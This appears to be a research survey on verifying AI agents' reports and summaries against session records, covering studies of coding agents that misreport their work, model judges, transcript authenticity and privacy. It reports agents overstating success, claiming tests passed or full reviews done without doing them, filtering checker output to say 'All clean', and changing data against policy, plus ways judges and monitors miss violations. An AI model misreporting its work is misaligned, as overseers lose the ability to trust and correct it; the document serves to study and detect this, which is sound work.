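| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |

The three best models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly level after two interactions and 16 points apart after 20, so a short test can rank models wrongly. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly.

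Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says the scores don't measure whether the edits satisfied a user. The models are also no longer current, since GPT-5.4 is from March 2026. OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4 in 16 months, so newer models probably lose less.

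Most of the damage came from a few sudden failures, although the averages look like slow decay. About 80% of the total loss came from round trips that each lost at least 10 points, and 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no such failure. The stronger models also tended to corrupt content rather than delete it, so a damaged document could look complete. Someone who checked a few rewrites at random would probably find nothing wrong.

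An overall comparison by a model judge isn't a good substitute. Laban and colleagues tried several general measures of similarity, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, and none accounted for more than 25% of the variation in the program's scores. The scoring is their own design, though they checked that scores fell in proportion when they removed or corrupted content. As with the retention judge, deciding in advance which items to compare was more reliable. For a compacted memory, that could mean comparing the standing instructions in each new summary with those in the previous one, because the earlier version will no longer be in the model's context after the next compaction.

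## Agents' reports of their own work, checked against the session record

When a coding agent finishes a task, it writes its user a message about what it changed and what it checked. Like a compacted memory, this work report condenses the session, but its reader is usually a person deciding whether to accept the work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, who coped with the volume of agent output by spot-checking it and skimming the agents' explanations and change summaries. Another agent may also resume the task in a fresh session and rely on the first agent's notes. If the first agent wrote that the tests passed, the second has little reason to run them again.

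Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, had a model search 20,574 real coding sessions for problems that developers had objected to or corrected. Of the 16,118 episodes that passed a second check, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work, for example by saying an upload had succeeded when it had failed. That share grew over time, even as problems overall became rarer. The growth may reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, which have more of these episodes, because it wasn't statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools taken separately. The figures exclude false reports that nobody noticed.

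### A false report is different from failed work

An agent can fail at a task and report the failure accurately, or do the task well and misdescribe it.

| | Accurate report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| The work succeeded | The agent adds four to-do files to the existing six and gives the total as ten | The agent adds the same four files but gives the total as 14 |
| The work failed | The agent says it couldn't issue the refund | The agent says it has issued the refund, but the database has no record of one |

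A benchmark that scores only the outcome counts both reports in the bottom row as the same failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) separates them. In 1,730 failed customer-service tasks, the agent's closing message claimed success in 36%, admitted failure or handed the customer on in 44%, and was unclear in the other 20%. *MCAIR* (2026) likewise counts an honest report of failure as faithful. It adds that a mismatch between report and record is not evidence of intentional deception, since the agent may have lost track of what it did.

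### Claims that agents withdrew

Yang and colleagues examined what such reports get wrong. They started with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' misreporting annotations and kept the cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected it, which left 395 claims. An admission alone is weak evidence because a model may give in to a user who insists, so two authors also compared each claim with the session record. They classified 339 claims and left 56 unresolved because the record didn't show what state the work had been in.

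They sorted the errors into four categories and eleven subtypes. The two authors agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa 0.757, averaged over the subtypes). In the table, "PR" stands for pull request, a proposed change to a shared code project.

| Category | Error | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | Wrong quantity | 11 | The agent reported 14 to-do files when there were ten |
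| | Wrong account of an action | 13 | It said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but one of them had only the supporting code |
| | Wrong check result | 21 | It filtered a code checker's output down to a line saying the run had finished, then reported "All clean" |
| Misattributed evidence | Wrong source | 3 | It traced some page markup to one component when the markup matched another |
| | Wrong object | 13 | It edited a settings list and credited the change to the card the user had asked about |
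| | Wrong version | 12 | It said a fix was "already on that PR", which had merged over an hour before the fix existed |
| Overstated success | Unfinished work | 110 | It said all the changes were in place, but other controls on the page still lacked the new menu |
| | Unhandled condition | 71 | It raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000, but the interface kept requesting 100 |
| | Partial check taken as proof | 56 | A plugin passed a test with a stand-in client, and the agent said it "should start normally", but it hung |
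| Faulty explanations | Unproven cause | 25 | It blamed silent audio on one function without isolating that function |
| | Wrong technical rule | 17 | It said a tool prints no closing message in a dry run, but the user had a dry run that printed one |

Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims, misreported observations for 13.3%, faulty explanations for 12.4% and misattributed evidence for 8.3%. A few claims fall into more than one category.

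Many of these claims accompany real work, which makes them hard to catch. In one case, an agent updating a pull request merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The pull request hadn't changed, because it tracked a contributor's copy of the project and the agent had pushed to the main repository. In another, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had been run on the previous version. To catch this, a checker has to find out which version the health check examined as well as whether it succeeded.

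The shares in the table cover only errors that users noticed and agents conceded. A feature that doesn't work is easier to notice than a wrong explanation of why it broke, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims. Correcting an error took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of 3 turns and 5.6 minutes.

### How FaithDetector works

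Yang and colleagues estimated how common unfaithful reports are from a separate random sample of sessions, taking one report from each. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The sessions come from developers who agreed to publish their logs, so the rate may be different for company projects.

They used the same sample to test FaithDetector, their claim-by-claim checker, which is GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the taxonomy. It receives the whole report and the session record up to the report, but not the user's later objections. Following the taxonomy, it checks, for example, whether the evidence belongs to the version the report names and which conditions a test covered.

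In the comparison method, the same model received the same records and the plain question about unfaithful claims. The counts below were calculated from the published rates, which imply that 484 of the 2,356 scored claims were unfaithful.

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
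| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

FaithDetector found more errors and raised fewer false alarms. In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the reader moves down, but the saved code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, but the plain question produced no clear objection.

FaithDetector still missed 63 unfaithful claims. One of its 42 false alarms was about a claim that an installation command had generated a particular file. The record showed that the file hadn't existed beforehand and that the command had succeeded. The command normally creates that file, so the annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had confirmed that the file was there afterwards.

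The improvement may have come from the taxonomy or from judging each claim separately. FaithDetector required a verdict on each claim, which the plain question didn't, and separate verdicts alone helped judges a great deal with clinical notes. Running FaithDetector's procedure without the taxonomy would show whether the taxonomy contributed.

The labels are a larger source of uncertainty. One author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations, which is a weaker check than having two people label independently. The kappa of 0.757 measures agreement on sorting admitted errors into subtypes, not on these labels. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the 93.06% too high. They also excluded unresolved claims from the scoring, and claims that nobody had extracted from a report couldn't affect the score. The score is therefore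 best read as agreement with the annotators on claims that could be settled from the record.

### Counting the files an agent opened

FaithDetector relies on a model both to reconstruct what happened and to interpret the report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave the first job to ordinary code. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service or 240 mathematical proofs, and to say how it scoped the review. The check then works as follows:

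1. For each file, a program lists the lines that occur in no other file in the collection.
2. After the run, it searches the results of the agent's tool calls, including those of any subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts. If one of a file's unique lines appears there, the file counts as opened. A file name alone isn't enough.
3. If the agent opened every file, the program marks the run complete without consulting a judge.
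4. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.8 receives the agent's final message, any saved report that the message doesn't repeat, and the lists of opened and unopened files. It decides whether the agent admitted the gap, left it unmentioned or claimed a full review. It never sees the transcript.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs across five tasks. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, although each collection of files fit in the context window of every proprietary model tested. The agent's report was misleading in 80.4% of these 774 incomplete runs. It claimed a full review in 52.8% and did not mention the unopened files in 27.5%. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof and reported that it had read all 240 in full. On the same task, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 proofs line by line and described the unread ones as the main gap in its review.

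The table shows six of the models, with percentages of their incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0 | 0.0 | 59.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6 | 1.9 | 75.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8 | 65.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0 | 30.0 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6 | 37.3 | 94.9 |
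| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4 | 39.7 | 96.2 |

The ranking depends heavily on whether silence counts as misleading. Claude Opus 5 has the lowest total of the twelve models, but Grok-4.6 made far fewer explicit false claims. Counting silence seems reasonable here because the agents had been prompted to describe the scope of their review. On a 221-file task, one agent reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but it had opened only 136 of them, and most readers would assume it had read them all.

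Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in each collection. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it opened every file. A false claim of full review can therefore hide real defects. When the agent admitted a gap, readers at least knew that the review was incomplete. These runs had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, partly because many came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to spot.

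In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents. Misleading reviews fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because far fewer reviews were incomplete (195 out of 600, down from 342). But the headline percentage, the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading, rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. On its own, that rise could give the wrong impression that delegation made the reports less honest overall.

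### What the code gains and what it can't test

Splitting the job makes the judge's part easy because it only has to compare a short text with a list. Confident wording can't lead it to conclude that the agent opened a file marked as unopened, whereas Advani found that judges reading whole sessions put too much weight on confident closing messages. Smyth and colleagues had the judge repeat each of its 774 verdicts eight times, and the results were unanimous for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a full review or just failed to mention the gap, which doesn't affect the 80.4% figure. However, repetition can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time.

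The method works only for facts that a program can compute from the log. It can show that an agent never opened a file, but not whether a fix works or a task is finished. In the study by Yang and colleagues, agents most often had to withdraw claims of these last two kinds.

The test is lenient even as a measure of reading, because a file counts as opened once the agent has seen one line of it. In 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent had seen less than half of the lines. In one run that the benchmark counts as complete, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had seen 57% of their lines. An agent can also see a line without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof to sign off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. Counting the lines it had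 seen would not expose the problem with that claim.

The rates also reflect how demanding the tasks were. Smyth and colleagues used large collections partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small code projects in which a shortcut would look like finished work. It tested 14 combinations of model and software, with 12 runs each. Most combinations had no runs in which the agent both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and two combinations had two such runs each. Agents may have little reason to cut corners on short tasks, so the 80.4% shouldn't be applied to agents' reports in general.

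Replacing a judge with code still leaves some discretion, because somebody has to write the rules. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) used fixed text patterns to find sessions in which the agent ran tests, the last run passed and the agent then claimed success. The original rules matched 61.3% of cases and an independent reimplementation matched 56.3%, although each program gives the same answer every time it runs.

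### How much of the work a report mentions

An agent's report can be free of false claims and still leave out most of the session. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured this on the public collection of sessions that Yang and colleagues also used. They matched each claim in an agent's final message to at most one action in the log, such as reading a file or running a command, and calculated

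omission = 1 − (number of actions that a claim refers to / number of actions in the log)

The average score over 5,115 sessions was 0.906, so the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This is less bad than it sounds, because the measure mostly reflects how short the reports are, and few readers would want a list of every file search. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, however good it is. Even a claim that the agent updated seven files would get credit for only one of them. The measure also gives an omitted file search the same weight as an omitted test failure.

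Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model reconstruct the types of action in the log from the report alone. Its average F1 was 0.202, so a reader will learn little from the report about how the agent worked. Reports omitted about the same amount whether or not developers later changed the agent's code (the difference was 1.6 percentage points), so a sparse report is a poor warning sign of bad work.

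The false claims they found are more worrying. In one report, the agent said "All tests pass", but it had only searched the text of the test files and had never run a test. In another, it said it had created a pull request, but according to the log it had inspected an earlier test run and read files. In a third, it said it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software could mark any claim about an outcome when the log contains no action that would have verified it. A simple program could do most of this for claims about tests and pushes.

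A checker should look for a reported action in the tool calls and ignore the agent's stated plan, which is least useful as evidence when the agent has departed from it. The further agents departed from their plans, the more the order of events in their reports resembled the plan instead of the log (rank correlation 0.55).

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich estimated that 35.3% of all claims lacked support, but they draw no conclusions from this figure because the model that judged many of the claims failed their validation. Of 99 claims they also labelled by hand, the model marked 67% as supported, while they marked 36%. Agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.185), and most of the model's errors favoured the agent.

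### When the record contains no evidence

A claim can be true even if nothing in the session record supports it. When an agent reports "All tests pass", the tests may indeed pass, although the agent never ran them or the user ran them in another window. The claim is still unfaithful, because a reader takes it to mean that the agent saw them pass. A checker can avoid a dispute over whether the tests would pass by reporting only "no test run found".

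If an event is missing from the log, how strongly that suggests it didn't happen depends on whether the log would have recorded it. A coding agent can open a file only through a tool call, so if a complete log contains no such call, the agent didn't open it. But whether a bug is fixed depends on the program itself, so a claim that it is fixed can be true even if no log entry shows it.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, required the strongest evidence for calling a report wrong. They asked coding agents to build new agents or improve existing ones, then compared the final reports with the session records, the delivered files and the feedback the coding agents had received. They counted a report as unsupported only if these sources contradicted it. A report that described only the tests during development was not counted as unsupported just because the finished agent later failed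 hidden tests.

Even so, 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved ones contained claims that the session record contradicted. In one, the coding agent vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. In another, it described improvements that existed only in a revision it had discarded. All nine were among the 40 reports of completion rather than the 21 in which the coding agent admitted partial completion or failure, so a checker with limited time should start with reports of completion. In a third set of tasks, where coding agents added features to existing agents, 13 of the 33 agents they delivered also reported outcomes that their own logs or stored data contradicted.

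The four main studies treat unclear cases differently.

| Study | What counts against the agent | What happens if the record can't settle a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The record contradicts the claim, or the claim goes beyond what the record establishes | The claim stays unresolved and out of the detector's score |
| Smyth and colleagues | The agent claims to have read files it never opened, or doesn't disclose the gap | The program leaves out any file without a unique line |
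| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (hand labels) | No action in the log supports the claim | The claim counts as unsupported |
| Wang and colleagues | The record contradicts the claim | The claim doesn't count against the agent |

Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful only if it contradicts the record or goes beyond it, so a missing test alone isn't enough. Unresolved claims could therefore include further errors. The reports that contain them are still counted among the 435, so the 37.24% figure may be too low.

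The narrative study's finding that 36% of 99 claims had support depends on how the coder resolved many borderline cases. In an earlier round of hand labelling, the options for the same claims included "partial", and 77% of the judgements were "partial". The second round, which produced the 36% figure, allowed only "supported" or "unsupported".

If a rule penalises only contradicted claims, an agent can satisfy it by saying very little. Yang and colleagues propose testing any scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one needlessly hedged. The score for the work should be the same for all three, but the score for reporting should differ. In an accurate report on the plugin that hung, the agent would say that startup took 19 milliseconds with a stand-in client and still needed checking in the real program. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested whether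 training on such scores would make agents' reports more faithful, and they warn that agents might instead learn to evade an imperfect detector.

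## What the transcript itself can and cannot settle

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed, and a model judge marks the report as false. A user who has only the report and the verdict must decide which output to trust. With the session record, the user can look for the test run, have a second checker repeat the comparison, or send the record to anyone who disputes the result. But the record settles the dispute only if it is genuine, accurate and complete enough, and whoever checks it uses it properly.

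### Repeating another judge's comparison

Petri is an open-source tool for finding bad behaviour in language models. An auditor model plays the user and simulates tools to draw the model under test into awkward situations. A judge model then reads and scores the conversation. The judge assesses behaviour rather than faithfulness, but its verdict is also derived from the transcript, so a reader can compare the two.

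According to Petri's *Scorer* documentation, the judge returns a summary, a justification, quotations from the transcript, and a score from 1 to 10 on each of several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that the judge must pick out its quotations before writing the summary and that it invents far fewer details this way, but gives no figures. A viewer highlights the quoted passages, so a reader who doubts a high score for deception can find the passage and check whether, for instance, the model corrected itself in the next turn. Quotations are less helpful with a low score, because a judge that overlooked a lie won't have quoted it.

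Anthropic reports that the judge can miss subtle misbehaviour, flag harmless behaviour and be inconsistent in borderline cases. In preliminary tests, when the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Judges sometimes gave high scores for misaligned behaviour when their instructions ruled out doing so, apparently because they had detected something and had no other category for it. Adding categories such as "disappointing" sometimes helped. The judge of the food-ordering agent similarly recorded cart errors under brand voice.

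The choice of judge also affected the scores. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but agreed with them more closely on models from other companies. Another judge, o4-mini, tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. Anthropic therefore averaged the scores of five judges. For its *Petri 2.0* (2026), three judges from different companies scored every transcript. Anthropic also advises users to read a sample of transcripts themselves.

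Very long sessions are impractical to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs that divides long agent sessions into labelled phases and links each label to the turns it came from. The paper's example is a research session in which the agents generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work the main agent delegated to 79 subagents. A reviewer can't read all of that but can check whether a particular label fits its turns.

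Pilditch and colleagues distinguish re-examining stored verdicts, which anyone with the files can do, from running the judges again, which may produce different labels. To repeat the analysis, a second team needs the category definitions, the judge models and their settings as well as the transcript. If it has only the transcript and reaches a different verdict, nobody can tell whether the first team made a mistake or asked a different question.

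### Parts that the checker never sees

A checker may receive less than the stored transcript. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent must follow the written policy of an airline or a shop. Before passing a conversation to a model judge, the software cut each tool result to 600 characters and, if the transcript exceeded 12,000 characters, kept only the beginning and the end. Of the 120 conversations that people had also labelled, 57 were over the 12,000-character limit, so the judge could have missed a customer's confirmation or the conditions of a booking.

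Shortening the transcripts made little difference in this case. When Im gave the judge the full transcripts, its agreement with the human labels changed by at most 2 percentage points, which could be chance. In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent changed the database when the policy required it not to. The judge passed all 11 with the shortened transcripts and 10 with the full ones. In one conversation that it passed, the agent cancelled a reservation against the airline's policy and the exchange ended politely.

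Missing information probably did matter elsewhere in the same study. Im also tested safeguards that review the evidence before an agent changes any data. These safeguards received a digest of the conversation, and in the cases Im traced, the digest omitted facts such as the order's status and that the customer had proved their identity. The safeguards then rejected valid requests. A developer who shortens transcripts can test whether this changes the results by also checking a sample in full. The checker's output should also state that the transcript was shortened, because "nothing in the transcript supports this claim" is a much weaker finding when it is based on only part of the transcript.

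Some material never reaches the stored transcript. One of Petri's scores measures whether a model's reasoning matches its answer, and Anthropic warns that this score may be unreliable because some providers hide part of the reasoning. Compaction can create another gap. When OpenAI added compaction to its developer interface in late 2025, it returned the compressed history as an encrypted item that the developer's software could send back but not read. Even a developer who has kept the original messages can't compare them with such an item, and can only find out what the model retained by asking it questions.

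A transcript can also leave out discarded attempts. Petri's auditor can rewind a conversation and try a different approach, and the viewer shows the abandoned branches next to the final one. Without them, a reader couldn't tell whether the model misbehaved on the first attempt or the tenth. Readers have the same problem when a user regenerates an answer several times and shares the worst one.

### Evidence that the judge had but did not use

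A fuller record doesn't necessarily help a judge. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, many of which involve simulated services such as email and calendars. Each service logs the requests it receives. In 86 of the tasks, rules also forbid certain actions, such as deleting a calendar event that the agent wasn't asked to delete. A program searches the tool calls and service logs for these actions, and a single match sets the task's score to zero.

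To test whether a model could replace the program, Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcript, including every tool call, and the code that contained the rules. They then repeated the test with the service logs added. The table compares Gemini's verdicts with the program's. A recovery failure means the agent hit a temporary error in a tool and never got it to work.

| What the judge received | Safety violations missed, out of 27 | Recovery failures missed, out of 118 | False alarms on 50 sound runs |
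|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript and grading code | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| The same, plus the service logs | 12 | 16 | 2 |

The judge missed the same 12 safety violations both times. Two people who didn't know which system had flagged each case agreed with the program about all 12. The better explanation Ye and colleagues give is that the judge doesn't reliably apply a rule over a long text and sometimes excuses what the agent did. They also suggest that some violations were visible only in the service logs or the final files, but their second test counts against the part about the logs.

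One kind of violation it missed was acting on an ambiguous request without clarifying it first. In one such benchmark task, the agent receives an email request to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people called Zhang. Sending the message to any of them without asking breaks the rule. A program can detect this just by finding the sent message, but a judge may decide that the Zhang in the finance department was a sensible choice for a message about a budget review.

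The result isn't limited to one small sample. With transcripts from 14 agent models, the judge missed 37 of 96 violations (38.5%). But that judge was a single call to one fairly cheap model, and a better judge would probably miss fewer. The strongest judge that Im tested passed 6 of the 11 forbidden database changes, while the weaker one passed nearly all of them. When the stronger judge also received the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

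The comparison also favours the program, because its own rules defined the 27 violations. If an agent did something harmful that no rule forbade, the harm would not appear in the table. Im's best check on forbidden changes had a similar advantage. This simple program compared whether a task called for a database change with whether one had happened. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but somebody has to supply the expected answer for each task, and the program can't tell whether a permitted change was the right one. Claw-Eval uses model judges only for questions that can't be reduced to a rule, such as the quality of a written answer. On 300 such items, the judges gave exactly the same score as people 95% of the time.

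People with the full record don't always agree either. Im and a colleague separately read the 120 labelled conversations together with the policies. They agreed reasonably well on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (Cohen's kappa 0.686), but much less on whether it had complied with the policy (0.306). The lower figure came after they met to settle on a criterion for compliance and judged the conversations again. Both had the same list of the agent's actions, so a longer transcript would not have resolved their disagreement about what the policy required.

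### Mistakes in transcripts of speech

The transcript of a typed chat is a copy of the messages, but a transcript of speech is an interpretation, because a person or program had to work out what was said and who said it. It can therefore contain errors before anyone summarises it.

In July 2026, the Indiana Court of Appeals complained about errors in the trial transcript in *Williams v. State*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026) reproduces the passage. Some typing errors changed the meaning of testimony, and some names were wrong. The transcript also listed the trial court as the speaker of the prosecution's closing argument, and the bailiff as the speaker of an objection that presumably came from the defense. The judges wrote that the errors "complicated but did not substantially impede" their review, and reminded the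 court reporter that appeals depend on accurate transcripts.

They suspected generative AI. 404 Media's *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says* also says the errors probably came from AI transcription services. Language Log's *Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) argues that the cause was almost certainly ordinary speech recognition and *diarization*, in which software works out who is speaking, and that the court reporter failed to correct the draft. That seems likelier, given how many of the errors concern speakers, although nobody has published which software the reporter used. The post wrongly names Jeffrey L. Marchal as the judge who wrote the opinion, which both other accounts attribute to Judge Felix.

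A checker that relies on such a transcript will accept wrong attributions and reject correct ones. If a summary of the trial attributed the closing argument for a conviction to the court, the checker would find the argument under the court's name and pass the summary. It would flag a correct summary that attributed the argument to the prosecution. String matching would confirm the quotation in both cases.

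The appeal judges spotted the errors because they know that a trial court doesn't make the prosecution's closing argument. A model judge could use such knowledge to flag turns attributed to implausible speakers. That knowledge helps much less with a meeting of three colleagues with similar jobs, any of whom might have promised to send the list. Only the recording can settle such a case, so anyone who relies on a transcript of speech should keep the audio and link each turn to its timestamp. The clinics that use ambient scribes face the same problem, because a checker that reads only the transcript will accept a drug name that the software misheard.

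### Proving that a transcript is genuine

A transcript that one party supplies may also have been edited. Anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before taking a screenshot, and a pasted log can be edited like any other text. Stronger evidence exists, but each kind proves something narrower than people may assume.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
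| Screenshot or pasted text | Nothing about where the words came from | Whether anyone edited them |
| Share link on the provider's site | The provider's server holds these messages | Hidden instructions, discarded answers and later turns |
| Log signed by the user | The text hasn't changed since the user signed it | Whether the user edited it first |
| Log signed by the provider | The provider vouches for this exact text | Anything the provider didn't record or sign |
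| Hardware attestation | Particular software produced this output from this input | Whether the output is true, and what happened outside that run |

A **share link** is the easiest of these for most people to use. The reader opens a page on the provider's site, so the person who shared the link can't rewrite the assistant's words. But the page may not include everything the model received. For example, if a user's saved settings tell the assistant to quote every fare as £45 and the page leaves those settings out, the assistant will appear to have made the price up. The owner may also be able to delete the page, so it helps to save a copy if you expect a dispute.

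A **signed log** doesn't depend on a web page staying online. The signer first computes a *hash* of the text, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character does, and then signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. To protect a whole conversation, each turn's hash can include the one before it:

hash of turn n = H(hash of turn n − 1, text of turn n)

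H is the function that computes the fingerprint. If someone changes £32 to £45 in turn 12, the hash of turn 12 and all later hashes change, so the last one no longer matches the signed value. Deleting a turn from the middle has the same effect, but deleting turns from the end may go undetected. If the provider signs a new hash after every turn, a user can present the transcript up to turn 12 with the hash signed at that point and leave out turn 13, where the assistant corrected the price.

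**Attestation** can also show how the text was produced. Some processors can run a program in isolation and sign a statement that identifies it. If the statement covers the model, the prompt and the reply, it can prove that this model produced this reply to this prompt. It doesn't prove that the reply is correct, and the reader still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and know which model the identifier refers to.

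The best evidence of what an agent did often comes from a party other than the agent. In Claw-Eval, the service logs the requests it receives, and the agent can't alter that log. Outside a benchmark, a mail server's records can confirm whether an agent sent an email, whatever the agent's transcript contains. A forger would have to change both the transcript and the server's records so that they match.

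### Words put in a model's mouth

Asking the model whether it really said something is a poor test, because it has only the history that the software sends it. If a developer changes "£32" to "£45" in one of its earlier answers, the model receives the altered text as its own earlier answer.

Petri's auditor can deliberately write part of the model's reply in this way. Anthropic used this in an experiment with 8,000 true-or-false logic puzzles, which all the models tested could solve more than 90% of the time. The auditor rewrote a model's reasoning in a similar style so that it led to the opposite answer, rewound the conversation, presented the altered reasoning as the model's own, and let the model complete the answer. Models were more likely to ignore the altered reasoning on easy puzzles than on hard ones. The experiment measured how much they relied on the reasoning. It can't show whether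 they recognised it as foreign, because a model can correct a mistake without knowing that somebody planted it.

Models can sometimes notice such insertions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say the word. Claude usually said it hadn't. But when the researchers also added the word's concept to the model's internal activity from before the reply, Claude more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason for it. Because the test used words that didn't fit the conversation, it may not show how well models would notice the more fitting words a forger would choose.

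A program with access to the model can instead calculate how likely the model was to produce each word. A sentence in the wrong style would stand out as unlikely, but £45 may be about as likely as £32 if nothing else in the conversation fixes the fare. If the original search result is still in the transcript, a reader can use it to spot a wrong price, but not to tell whether the assistant misread the fare or somebody edited the answer later. The provider's stored copy would settle that question, if the provider has kept it and will release it.

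### What a shared transcript exposes

Sharing a transcript to prove one sentence can reveal everything else in the conversation. A patient's consultation covers more than the disputed dose, and an agent's session may contain passwords or other people's emails.

Share links have already exposed conversations on a large scale. In July 2025, Fast Company reported that Google's search results included thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations, some about people's health and relationships. The users had created a link and ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, but many evidently didn't realise that strangers would find it through a search engine. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked to have the pages removed from search results. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which users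 had exposed just by pressing the share button.

Sharing only the relevant turns keeps more of the conversation private, but it brings back the problem of missing context. A signed record can reduce this tradeoff. The provider hashes each turn separately, adding a random value so that nobody can guess a short message from its hash, and signs the list of hashes. The user can then reveal turn 12, for example, along with its random value, and keep the rest private. A reader can verify that turn 12 belongs to the signed conversation and see how many turns are hidden. The reader still can't know whether a hidden turn changes the meaning of turn 12, such as by making a booking conditional on the price. A reviewer whom both sides trust could read the whole conversation in private and check.

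### Keeping the full history on disk

The person most likely to need an old transcript is often its owner, who doesn't have to share it. Details missing from a compacted memory are lost for good only if the software discards the original. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping every message on record and giving the agent a tool to read selected parts.

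In their example, an agent tosses a coin again and again. No summary of limited length can keep every result, but if the results are all saved in a file, the agent can look up the one it needs. A saved record also lets a checker compare each new summary with the original messages instead of with the previous summary.

Belcak and colleagues tested selective reading on seven benchmarks with long inputs, mostly documents. The models used ordinary command-line tools to search the text, which was stored in files. Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher this way than when it received the entire text at once, depending on the benchmark and settings. GPT 5.6 Sol scored between 1 and 31 points higher. Some of the texts contained wrong numbers that a later passage corrected, much as an assistant might correct a fare.

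These are strong results, but Belcak and colleagues didn't test the method on an agent's own saved history. A benchmark question implies that there is something to find, but an agent that has lost the instruction "don't act until I tell you to" and then receives the message "Keep going" has no obvious reason to search for it. Standing instructions therefore still belong in the context, for example in the separate list that worked well against compaction. The agent can look up prices, file names and earlier decisions when it needs them.

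Keeping a complete history also increases the privacy risk. A history that stays on the user's own machine won't appear in a search engine, but anyone who gains access to the machine can read months of conversations. Encrypting the files and deleting them after a fixed period limits the damage, although nobody can check a disputed summary against a deleted conversation.
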